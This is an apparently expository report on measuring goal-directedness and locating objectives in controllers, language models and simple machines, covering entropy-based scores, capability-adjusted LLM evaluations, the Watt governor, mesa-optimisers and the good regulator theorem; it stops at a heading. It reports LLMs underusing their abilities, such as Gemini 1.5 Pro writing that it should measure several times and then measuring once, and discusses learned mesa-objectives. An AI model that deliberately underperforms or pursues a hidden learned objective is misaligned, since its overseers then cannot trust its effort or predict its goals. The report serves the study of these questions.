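For a single decision, the policies in the second step choose each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures rationality. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1.

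A mouse that always goes to the cheese fits the limit of infinite β, which predicts every choice with certainty and has an average logarithm of 0. Random guessing has ln(1/2), or −0.69. The score is therefore ln 2, about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time fits β = ln 2, and its score is

0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 − ln(1/2) ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

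The scores measure evidence that the mouse's choices aren't random. After eight successes in ten trials, the 80% policy makes those choices 6.9 times as probable as coin tossing does, and after ten successes in ten, the perfect policy makes them 1,024 times as probable. Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because β halves. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its choices are just as hard to explain by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

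If the system can't affect the utility, its score is zero. Every policy then achieves the same average utility, and the most random of them is the uniform policy, so the fourth step subtracts the uniform policy's result from itself. For example, a mouse scores zero for the goal of making it rain, even if it does rain, because the mouse can't affect the weather.

Because the score compares a goal's predictions with chance, a high score does not show that the goal describes behaviour better than a rule does. The rule "go where the smell comes from" predicts the perfect mouse exactly as well as the goal "get the cheese". If the utility could depend on the mouse's actions, every deterministic policy would have the highest possible score, because a utility could reward the policy for doing whatever it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness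 with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful. They avoid this problem by letting the utility depend only on other variables, such as the states that the actions lead to.

With that restriction, even a perfectly regular rule can score zero. Suppose a system always switches between states A and B, and the utility depends only on the state. If A is better, the model predicts that the system will tend to stay in A and leave B. If the model gives probability q to leaving B, it gives 1 − q to leaving A. The system leaves both equally often, so the model predicts best when the product q(1 − q) is highest. This happens at q = 1/2, which is random guessing, so the score is zero for every utility over the two states.

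### Goals that nobody has named

When the observer has no particular goal in mind, as is often the case, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. If the mouse's utility depends only on whether it gets the cheese, there are three cases to try: getting the cheese is better than not getting it, worse, or no different. For larger problems, they represent the utility with a small neural network and adjust the network and β together to predict the behaviour as well as possible. They raise β when the real system earns more utility than the model of it, and lower β when the system earns less.

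They tested both versions on a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, but the squares between them are a cliff, and wind often blows it a square further up than intended. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 10 for falling off, and a penalty of 1 for every other step. Scores add up over a run, and each move adds at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

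One experiment scored optimal policies as the goal grew from one square to four. For the true reward, the score was 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. More policies achieve an easier goal, so achieving it is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming for it. With an unknown utility, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one described it better. The method guarantees only a lower bound, so the unknown-utility score can fall below the true-reward score, as it did with one square (34.3). A perfect search could have found the true reward and matched its score.

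The other experiment mixed random moves into the policy. With 10% random moves, the score for the true reward was only 2.4, compared with 26.1 for the best utility the network found. With 70%, both scores were 0.1 or less. A score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for a policy that mostly makes the best move. This is probably because, in the model, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, whereas random moves are as common at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. A low score can therefore mean that a system has the goal but makes mistakes that don't fit the model.

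### Ability and willingness

A system can also score badly because it lacks the ability to do better. Suppose one mouse has a perfect nose but goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and another always follows its nose, which is right 80% of the time. If the observer records only where the cheese was, both mice score 0.19.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how fully a system uses the abilities it has:

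goal-directedness = (actual result − random result)/(best result given its abilities − random result)

The mouse with the good nose scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The mouse with the poor nose scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1, because it could not have done better.

In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues applied the formula to eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one task, the model had to choose two blocks from a set of three, four or five and build the tallest tower it could. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%, but the model could measure any number of times. To estimate how well it could measure, they separately asked it to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would choose if it made errors of that size in the main task. With five blocks,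 two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average and the two tallest make 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring ability would get it to 17 cm but it reaches 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of a possible 2 cm over the random average, so its score is 0.75.

Most of the models did not use their full abilities. They took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but took only one. The length of the conversation did not fully explain the decline, because the Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that the answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell far short of what its abilities allowed.

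Ability and willingness differed most clearly in a task that required building two towers of similar height despite random disturbances. No model did this perfectly, but the score compared each model's performance with what its abilities predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because the two roughly matched. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the design. In a forum post, *GDM paper*, a reader put Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and concluded that the measure was mostly saturated. Telling newer models apart would require harder tasks.

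The formula assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model made equally little effort on both, the formula would underestimate its ability and so overestimate its willingness. Everitt and colleagues also measure only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, in which case stopping after one measurement serves that goal instead.

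Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a second goal of this kind by changing the task. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a marked square on a grid. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it always succeeded. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short paths, it picked up a useless key on one of them 67% of the time. "Reach the marked square" predicts most of these moves, but a goal that also gives some value to keys predicts them better.

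### What depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such number measures a property of the system. If the grid contains no cheese, for example, every strategy is equally good at getting it, so they argue that any agent counts as directed towards anything it cannot influence. They concede that the score in this case is zero but object that zero is also the highest score possible there. That seems harmless, since zero means that the behaviour provides no evidence for the goal. They are less sure that the score is zero for a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, because its choices lead to different paths. But MacDermott and colleagues' proof requires only that every policy has the same average utility, so this mouse scores zero as well. The capability-adjusted formula fails in such cases, because it divides by zero when the best possible result is the same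 as the random result, as it is for a stone.

Their point about granularity, that the mouse may want a particular cheese or any cheese, is harder to answer, but offering the mouse a choice partly answers it. If cheddar is at one end of the corridor and brie at the other, a mouse that always goes to the cheddar scores 0.69 for wanting cheddar and zero for wanting any cheese, because both ends satisfy the second goal. If two goals call for the same actions in every situation the observer has seen, no score based on that behaviour can separate them.

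The measure has difficulty with other agents because it treats everything around the system as an environment with fixed probabilities. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may have anticipated that. An observer who knows how the second mouse responds can include its responses in the environment and score the first mouse as before. Walking away could then count as a good move. This no longer works if the second mouse changes its strategy in response to the first. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The problem has no good general solution yet, which is a serious limitation for language models that work with people and with one another.

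Their broadest objection is that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how a system relates to the framework used to model it. Abel and colleagues hold a similar view of agency. They use the term "reference frame" for the observer's choices, such as where to draw the system's boundary and which causal variables to consider. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

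This does not follow, because a quantity can be relative without being arbitrary. A car's speed relative to the road is a fact that nobody can change by preferring another number. The 80% mouse's score of 0.19 is relative in the same way to the decision, information and utility that the observer chooses. Some of these choices also predict behaviour better than others, and the observer doesn't control which. An observer who includes the unreliable smell in the model of the second mouse will predict its moves perfectly and raise its score to 0.69. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames.

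Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the scores as tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions prominently and apply the methods in suitable settings. A limit to the comparison with speed supports their caution. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but no general formula converts a mouse's score for cheese into its score for relieving hunger. MacDermott and colleagues prove only that if the mouse's moves affect its hunger solely through whether it gets the cheese, its best score over all utilities for cheese is at least as high as its best score over all utilities for hunger. The score therefore cannot show that the mouse wants the cheese only because it is hungry.

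## Explicit objectives, embedded objectives and mere descriptions

The hand-tuned cart, the cart with gains calculated in advance and the cart that uses x² + u² as it runs all follow u = −x − √2·v. Measures of goal-directedness use only behaviour, so they cannot tell the three apart. To find the objective in each case, we have to look at what the cart stores and computes, and at how it was made.

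### Where the objective is in each cart

For the first, hand-tuned cart, x² + u² is only an as-if objective. But the builder wanted the cart to stop smoothly and kept or rejected settings on that basis, so a smooth stop is an embedded objective of this cart, though a vaguer one than x² + u².

The second cart stores the same two gains as the first, so nobody could tell them apart by dismantling them. The cost is an embedded objective only because the engineer used it to choose the gains. If the engineer had written x² + 4u² in the notebook, the gains would have been 1/2 and 1. Copying the notebook into a spare part of the cart's memory would put the cost physically inside the cart, but the cost would still have no effect on the motor.

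The third cart uses model predictive control. Its computer stores the cost, a model of how pushes move the cart, and a search procedure. Many times a second, it goes through the following steps:

1. It generates plans for the next ten seconds of pushes.
2. It predicts the motion that each plan would cause and adds up x² + u² along the way.
3. It applies the first push of the cheapest plan, discards the rest, and starts again from the new position.

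With plans this long and steps this short, the push is practically the same as the formula's, although the gains appear nowhere in memory. Changing the stored u² to 4u² immediately makes the cart behave as if its rule were u = −x/2 − v. This corrects both gains at once because the program computes each push from the cost.

A cost can also be only half explicit. Suppose the computer stores V, the lowest total cost obtainable from each state, and always picks the push that minimises x² + u² plus the rate of change of V. Since x² is the same for every push, it doesn't affect the choice, and editing it to 4x² would change nothing. Distance from the mark matters only through V, which the engineer worked out in advance. The penalty on effort does affect the choice, and changing it to 4u² would divide every push by four. But the resulting rule would not be the best one for the new cost, because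 V was computed from the old one.

### A target without a cost

A fourth cart needs no computer. If we attach it to the mark with a spring of stiffness 1 and a damper of strength √2, it moves exactly like the others. The biologist David McFarland would have called this cart goal-seeking. In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008), he distinguished three kinds of system:

- A goal-achieving system recognises its goal on arrival. An example would be a cart that rolls about at random and stops when it happens to cross the mark.
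- A goal-seeking system moves towards an end state that nothing in it represents, like a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl.
- A goal-directed system contains a representation of the goal, which guides its behaviour.

*Goal-Directed Systems and the Good* (1992) draws a similar line between a pendulum returning to rest and a woodpecker hunting for grubs.

A thermostat with a dial counts as goal-directed in this scheme. According to *The Things We Do*, a human operator provides its goal, and a signal sent to the comparator represents it. Turning the dial from 20 to 22 °C raises both switching thresholds by two degrees. But the thermostat stores no cost function and never compares plans. It also doesn't store the fact that the heater warms the room. If an electrician replaced the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat would cool the room whenever it was too cold.

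A system can therefore have both an explicit target and an embedded cost. The second cart would have both if its user could type in a new position for the mark. McFarland's third category includes that cart, the model predictive controller and human planning, although only the last two involve working out how to reach the goal.

### The queen that comes out early

Dennett once heard a chess program's designer say that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful for prediction, since an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program expressed this idea. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asks in what sense the program could contain that information.

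He begins by pointing out that the text of the program is the wrong place to look. A program might contain a rule to set the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. When this rule applies in the opening, the running system constructs the goal "deploy the queen", although the text never mentions the queen. Cummins sets this case aside and describes others in which no such goal ever appears:

- The program considers weaker pieces first and turns to stronger ones only if no move scores well enough. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, so it reaches the queen too soon.
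- The program tries clumsily to control the centre. Good opponents respond in ways that leave the queen as the only defender of its knights.
- The program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen".

In the first two cases, early queen moves are a side effect that is convenient to describe as a goal. They are not even an embedded objective, because nobody designed or selected the program to make them. Cummins says that in the second case the goal really belongs to the opponent.

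In the third case, the programmer did intend the queen to come out, but Cummins denies that the program believes it should. The program executes the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. By contrast, it can reason from its record of where the pieces stand, and correct that record. The gains in the first two carts are like the queen instruction, because the carts apply them but cannot reason about them.

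### Solving once or solving every time

Cummins also compares two people faced with an appliance that won't start. The novice knows that unplugged appliances don't work and concludes that the plug needs checking. The expert has a rule, "if it doesn't start, check the plug", and needs no reasoning.

In machine learning, the expert's shortcut is called amortisation, because it spreads the work of a calculation over many uses. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) contrasts direct optimisers, which search for a good answer to each new problem, with amortised ones, which learn from many solved examples to go straight from problem to answer. The third cart optimises directly. A neural network trained to copy its pushes would be amortised, as is AlphaGo's policy network when it plays without search. A direct optimiser can often improve its answer by computing for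 longer, whereas an amortised rule gives the same answer however much time it has. In an unfamiliar situation, the quality of that answer depends on how well the rule generalises from its examples. The objective behind an amortised rule is normally embedded.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) draws a related distinction. A selection process can try many candidates, score them and keep the best, as gradient descent and natural selection do. A control process, such as a thermostat or a guided missile, gets one attempt and can't go back. The third cart's controller does both, since it controls the real cart by selecting among simulated plans. The first cart's controller only controls, but its builder selected the gains by trying different ones at the workbench.

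This suggests looking for an objective where there is selection, because selection needs some way of scoring candidates and control does not. But the score need not be written down. In natural selection, it is simply which organisms leave descendants.

### Mesa-objectives and bottle caps

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. If training produces such a system, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective a mesa-objective. The paper contrasts this with the behavioural objective, which is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behaviour.

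All the carts have x² + u² as a behavioural objective, even the one on a spring. Only the third cart is an optimiser, and it is not a mesa-optimiser, because a programmer wrote its search procedure.

Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) gives the reason for looking inside. If something is an optimiser whenever an outcome is much more likely with it than without it, then a bottle cap is an optimiser for keeping water in the bottle. Hubinger and colleagues reply that people have optimised the cap to hold water but that the cap itself runs no optimisation. In this report's terms, its objective is embedded. Filan also mentions his liver, without which he would have less money in the bank. The liver is a worse problem for the definition, because nothing ever selected livers for their effect on bank balances.

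Internal search seems too strict a test of whether an objective is explicit, though. For a quadratic cost, a computer can skip the search and solve the Riccati equation, which gives the best gains directly. Suppose a cart stores the cost x² + u² and a model of itself, and re-solves the equation whenever either changes. It never compares plans, but editing the cost has the same effect as in the third cart, because both carts use the cost to work out what to do.

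### What the Watt governor represents

James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine from running too fast or too slow, without any memory or program. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in cognitive science in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). He compared it with an imaginary computational governor that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a valve adjustment, carries it out and starts again. Watt's device does the same job without these steps. Van Gelder denied that even the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, for four reasons:

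1. Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations.
2. A correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make one represent the other.
3. There isn't even a simple correlation, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes.
4. Angle and speed continuously determine each other, which is too subtle a relationship for the concept of representation.

In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel replies that one thing represents another if some process uses it as a stand-in. The valve uses the arm angle as a stand-in for the flywheel's speed. That speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert it into a form that the linkage could use. The arms lag behind the speed and so briefly misrepresent it, but any representation can be wrong. A stand-in also doesn't have to be independent of what it stands in for.

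Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, suspects that people resist this conclusion because the governor's arms push the valve as well as carrying information to it. He proposes asking whether the information could be separated from the particular mechanism. It could be in the governor, since a speed sensor and an electric motor could do the arms' job.

Bechtel's argument is convincing, but it shows only that the governor contains a measurement. To contain a goal, the governor would need something that represents the speed the engine should run at. The equations in Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give reason to doubt that there is one such speed. In their model, the engine settles at a speed inversely proportional to the square root of its load, so doubling the load lowers the speed by 29%. Keeping the engine at a constant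 speed therefore describes Watt's aim better than it describes what this governor does.

In *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) go further than Bechtel and argue that the governor computes. On their account, a physical system computes if its states represent abstract quantities, its physical changes match an abstract calculation closely enough, and some entity uses the result. In the governor, the height of a sliding collar represents the speed, and the collar's movement gives the new valve setting. The user is the engine, which stands in for the engineer who designed the system.

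They conclude that every control system computes, including a thermostat and a driver who keeps adjusting the car heater. This answers van Gelder but does not help locate an objective, because all the carts with motors compute in this sense. The governor computes a valve setting without using a cost function, and it is ultimately the engineer who wants the engine to run steadily.

Horsman and colleagues identify a reference position for the collar, which an operator can change only by altering the linkage. I would put a governor with an easily adjustable linkage in the same class as a thermostat with a dial.

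### A cost written for the governor

Baltieri and colleagues show how easily an observer can also attribute a cost function to the governor. They use active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both reduce free energy, which in simple cases is a weighted sum of squared prediction errors.

They attribute to the governor a belief that the arm angle ψ returns by itself to a value ψ₀. If the attributed belief is strong enough, the governor's "estimate" of the angle stays at ψ₀ whatever the arms do. Apart from constants, the free energy is then

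½π(ψ − ψ₀)²

where π is the confidence the governor supposedly has in its measurements. Action reduces this error at a rate proportional to π(ψ − ψ₀). With suitable constants, the result is the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium.

The match is less impressive than it looks because Baltieri and colleagues choose the constants to produce it. For example, they set π to a ratio that includes the flywheel's inertia. The target angle ψ₀ also depends on the load, so an observer has to give the governor a new goal whenever the load increases. Baltieri and colleagues also remark that one could equally treat the engine as an agent that controls the governor.

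They rightly conclude from this that looking for the model inside the governor would be a category mistake, because the model's uncertainties belong to the observer. They recommend using active inference to describe systems, but warn against reading its models as parts of those systems.

The same mathematics can describe something that really is in the controller. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) describes simulations of a block on a frictionless surface, which is the same plant as the cart. One controller used gains calculated from a quadratic cost. The other had a deliberately false model of the world, in which an imaginary spring pulled the block to the mark and a damper, also imaginary, slowed it down. This controller predicted what it would sense if the spring were real, and pushed the block until the actual readings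 agreed. When an unexpected outside force acted on the block, the first controller let it drift away from the mark, while the second could compensate.

The second controller stores its goal as a false belief. Unlike the governor's supposed belief, this one is in the program, and moving the imaginary spring's anchor would change where the block stops.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, describe this as the difference between being a model and having one. An observer can treat the governor as a model of its environment, but the governor has no model that it uses to make inferences. They regard the difference as one of degree. They suggest that the claim that a system has a model is justified if it leads to new, testable predictions.

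The carts give an example of such a prediction. Suppose we double the cart's mass and enter the new mass in the third cart's model. Since that cart uses its model, we can predict that its rule will change to u = −x − 2v, which is optimal for the heavier cart. The second cart has no model to update, so its damping will stay at √2 until the engineer recalculates it.

### Beliefs that have to update

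An observer who attributes beliefs to a machine can also check them against its internal workings. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give exact conditions for this. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world.) Their machine has internal states, receives inputs and produces an output that depends on its internal state. An interpretation map assigns a belief to each internal state, in the form of probabilities for the hidden states of some world. The observer also supplies a model of that world and a reward. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

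1. Whenever an input moves the machine from one internal state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is what Bayes' rule gives when applied to the old belief and the input.
2. The machine's output in each state is the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

Their example is based on a problem with two hidden states that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. Under the map, m is the probability of the first hidden state, so m = 0 represents certainty that the hidden state is the second. In the model, the hidden state then becomes the first or the second with equal probability, and an input of 1 has a probability of 1/5 in the first and 3/5 in the second. After that input, Bayes' rule gives the first hidden state a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The machine does move to m = 0.25, as the interpretation requires.

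The first condition excludes some natural descriptions. Suppose an observer describes a thermostat as 70% sure that a window is open when its heater is on. The observer also assumes that the window stays as it is and that a cold reading is twice as likely if it is open. Another cold reading should then raise the belief to 82%. But the heater stays on, so the thermostat's internal state does not change, and one state cannot stand for both beliefs.

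Consistency still does not rule out trivial goals. For any deterministic machine, we can invent a world whose hidden state always equals the machine's internal state, and reward the machine for following its own rule. The attributed beliefs then update perfectly, and every output is optimal. Biehl and Virgo say that the hidden states and rewards need not physically exist and that the machine never observes the rewards. Their conditions tie the beliefs to the machine's internal states but do not tie the goal to anything in the machine.

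### A working criterion

Psychologists usually require more than this to call something a goal. Elliot and Fryer's definition, quoted in *On Having a Goal*, requires that a representation of a possible future influence present behaviour. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* counts an action as goal-directed only if the agent knows what its actions cause in the current situation and selects them using representations of desired outcomes.

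This suggests that a controller's objective is explicit if some state of the running system encodes it, and the system chooses actions by combining that state with stored information about their consequences. A good sign of an explicit objective is that changing that state alone makes the system's actions suit the new objective in a wide range of situations.

The third cart and the one that solves the Riccati equation both meet this criterion. The copied notebook fails because the cart never uses it. A thermostat's dial encodes a target that affects every switch, but the thermostat contains no information about what its heater does, so it meets only half of the criterion. The block with the imaginary spring comes closer, although it only contains information about how its actions affect its readings.

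The sign can mislead. Imagine a cart with a knob that sets r in the cost x² + r·u². Turning the knob from 1 to 4 changes the rule to u = −x/2 − v. The computer behind the knob might do this in several ways:

| What the computer does when the knob turns | What it stores |
|---|---|
| Looks up the new gains | A table that the engineer calculated in advance |
| Calculates gains of 1/√r and √(2/√r) | A formula that is valid only for this cart |
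| Solves the Riccati equation | The cost and a model of the cart |
| Searches through plans | The cost, a model of the cart and a search procedure |

The table is amortised and the last two methods use an explicit cost, but the formula is hard to classify because it takes r from the knob and uses it correctly, while the rest of the cost and the model of the cart no longer appear explicitly.

Trained networks are even harder to test, because no part of them is labelled as the cost. A network might spread a goal over many weights that also serve other purposes, or construct one only for certain inputs, like the chess program that generates the goal of deploying its best piece. Researchers would have to find the state that encodes the goal, if there is one, before they could change it and observe the effect.

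## Whether successful behaviour requires an internal model or goal

Searching a trained network for an explicit objective would be easier if we knew that anything sufficiently capable must contain one. According to *Agent structure problem*, a page on the Dovetail research group's wiki, Scott Garrabrant asked in a short 2019 post whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He meant an architecture with something like a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

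### Lookup tables and where they come from

A giant lookup table, which lists an action for every possible history of inputs, is a counterexample to the claim that successful behaviour requires an internal model or goal. It could steer a robot exactly as a planner would, without any model, goal or search. But if each reading has ten possible values, a table that covers the first hundred readings has more than 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A table that large could not be filled with good actions by luck.

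Garrabrant did not accept the table as a direct counterexample, because the only way to produce a table that acts like an agent may be to have an agent work out the entries. A program that prints every possible table would also print the agent-like ones, but someone would still have to search the output for them. His longer conjecture is that the agent-like architecture must be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

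The cart whose engineer stored only two gains fits this version, because the engineer had a cost function, a model of the cart and a way of using the model to minimise the cost. Animals are harder to place. The digger wasp *Sphex* responds to the same stimulus with the same routine every time. One reader suggested that the search had happened through evolution, among the wasp's ancestors. Garrabrant leaned towards counting evolution as agent-like architecture, but another researcher thought it was nothing like an agent and offered ant colonies as a counterexample.

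If evolution counts, the conjecture is close to the claim that very unlikely successes need an explanation. That claim is plausible, but we can infer little about the system from it. A past search might have left the system with an embedded objective but no explicit one. Several theorems seem to support the stronger claim that a successful system must itself contain a model.

### The good regulator theorem

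The most famous argument that successful regulation requires a model comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They consider a system whose state varies at random, a regulator that responds to the state with an action, and an outcome that depends on both. Regulation is successful if the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, a measure of unpredictability. They prove that the simplest successful regulator always responds to a given state with the same action. They call this regulator a model because it maps each state of the system to one action.

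To see why, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes causes outcome A and sometimes outcome B. Making whichever is more common overall slightly more likely in that state would make the outcomes more predictable, so this regulator was not the best possible. The best regulator might still alternate between two actions that have the same outcome, but it gains nothing from this, and the simplest one always takes the same action in a given state.

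This claim is much weaker than the paper's title. Conant and Ashby point out that some equally successful regulators are not models, although they call these "unnecessarily complex". The mapping can also be trivial. Suppose a street cleaner can clear the litter on calm days but not on windy ones, and half of all days are windy. Working every day leaves the street clean half the time, which gives an entropy of one bit, while never working leaves it littered every day, which gives an entropy of zero. Lower entropy counts as better regulation here, so the cleaner who never works is the better regulator, and doing nothing in all weather counts as a model of the weather.

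*Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) tries to repair the result. A reader responded to the post with a similar objection about rubbish in the streets, and Wentworth replied that one can define the outcome variable so that lowering its entropy amounts to maximising a utility. This definition handles the case of the idle cleaner, but it does not make a fixed response to each state any more like a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) extends the proof to outcomes that are partly random.

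In Wentworth's main repair, the regulator receives information in two stages and has limited memory. Suppose a traveller reads a weather forecast in the morning and learns only later how inconvenient it will be to carry an umbrella. The traveller should take it if the chance of rain exceeds a threshold that depends on the inconvenience. If the threshold is always 50%, the traveller only needs to remember whether the forecast was above or below that, and can safely forget whether it was 20% or 40%. But if the threshold is sometimes 30%, those two forecasts can call for different actions, so the traveller has to remember which it was.

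In general, the memory must distinguish any two states of knowledge that call for different actions in at least one later situation. If the situations are varied enough, it must distinguish all states of knowledge. If it also holds no more than it needs, it must treat two differently worded forecasts of 40% as the same. Its contents then correspond exactly to the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the states of the world. This is a much better reason to speak of a model, because something inside the regulator has to carry the information from one stage to the next. A commenter added that an observer can't tell what the contents mean from the memory alone, since different worlds can require the same memory. The observer also needs to know how the regulator uses it.

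In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues drop the simplicity requirement and ask only that the regulator can keep the combined state of itself and its environment within some good set. They prove that an observer can then always interpret the regulator as having beliefs that it updates in response to its sensors. These beliefs are sets of possibilities, without probabilities.

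We can attribute such beliefs by listing, for each internal state of the regulator, the environments that can occur with it while regulation succeeds. For a thermostat that keeps a room between about 19.5 and 20.5 °C, the list is nearly the same whether the heater is on or off, so the thermostat always "believes" that the room is in that range. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model may be trivial, and use this to explain how robots with no apparent model can perform tasks well. They also state that the observer chooses the good set, which might be a designer's specification or a biologist's guess about an organism's evolutionary history. Their theorem therefore starts from a goal the observer supplies.

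### A cart in a steady wind

Control theory has a related result, the internal model principle. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever generates them. The cart shows what this means. Suppose a steady wind pushes it with a force of 0.1. Under the rule u = −x − √2·v, the cart comes to rest 0.1 from the mark, because only there does the motor push back hard enough. We can correct this by adding an integrator, a stored number z that grows at a rate equal to x:

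u = −x − √2·v − z/4

The cart can now rest only where z stops changing, at the mark. There the motor must cancel the force of the wind, so z settles at 0.4. If the wind were twice as strong, z would settle at 0.8. The stored number thus represents the strength of the wind, although the cart has no wind sensor. Once the cart is at the mark, z also stays constant, as the wind does.

The model is limited to constant winds. If the wind grows by 0.01 every second, z must keep growing to match it, which it can do only if x is not zero. The cart therefore settles 0.04 from the mark. The controller would need a second integrator to remove this error, so that it could reproduce a steady increase while x stays at zero.

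Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind a general version of the principle. The environment develops independently of the controller, which can observe the whole plant. From any starting point, the combined system eventually reaches the target states and stays there. Once there, the controller runs without needing its inputs, as z does when x is zero, and each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. For the cart, each wind strength goes with one value of z. Under these assumptions, the controller's states mirror the environment's states and change in step with them.

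Baltieri and colleagues find the last assumption hard to motivate. Without it, they can still prove that the controller models the combined system of environment, plant and controller. The third assumption is also strong, since a controller that faces constant noise has to keep reacting to stay near its target. The model is a mapping that a theorist draws between two systems, so it can be trivial. For example, the original cart in still air has a controller with no memory and therefore only one state, and mapping every state of the world to that state meets the definition.

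Their new result is that any model of this kind also has a Bayesian interpretation, again with sets of possibilities. When z is 0.4, we can say that the cart believes the wind's force is 0.1. This belief is odd because, once the cart has reached the mark, its updates no longer depend on what the cart observes.

The integrator contains no goal. If someone moves the zero point of the position sensor by 10 cm, the cart parks 10 cm from the mark, and z still settles at 0.4. Nor does the model determine the cost. By Kalman's method, in still air the rule above minimises

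z²/16 + 0.29x² + u²

If we replace z/4 with z/8, the rule minimises z²/64 + 0.65x² + u² instead. The integrator then settles at 0.8 and corrects for the wind more slowly. Both carts represent the wind equally well, so someone who understood the integrator perfectly would not know which cost the cart was minimising.

### Whether a thermostat has an implicit model

The thermostat has no part like z. Contributors to the forum LessWrong once disagreed about whether such simple controllers nevertheless have an implicit model. One argued that a model consists of signals inside a system that relate to one another as the corresponding properties outside it do. On this view, the rule "turn on when it is too cold" is what the thermostat does and does not correspond to anything outside it. The designer had a model but did not put it into the device.

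A thermostat shares mutual information with its environment because its sensor indicates the temperature. Two things share mutual information when knowing the state of one helps to describe the other more briefly. An opponent proposed that any controller that shares mutual information with its environment has a model of it, but a thermometer and a stone lying in the sun also pass this test, and neither controls anything.

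Another contributor had a better argument for implicit models. In linear problems with quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, the best linear controller does exactly what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would do. If the reasoner took over, it could get everything it needed to know from the controller's state and current signals. In that sense, the controller has an implicit model. The contributor conceded that one controller can be optimal for several problems, so we can work out its implicit model of the disturbances only by assuming a cost, and its implicit cost only by assuming a model.

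This is the same trade-off between beliefs and goals, so an implicit model of this kind cannot be independent evidence for a goal. Neither definition seems right for trained networks, which may use a model without having a separate part for it. Mutual information with the environment is too weak a test, because almost any object has it.

### Reading a world model from behaviour

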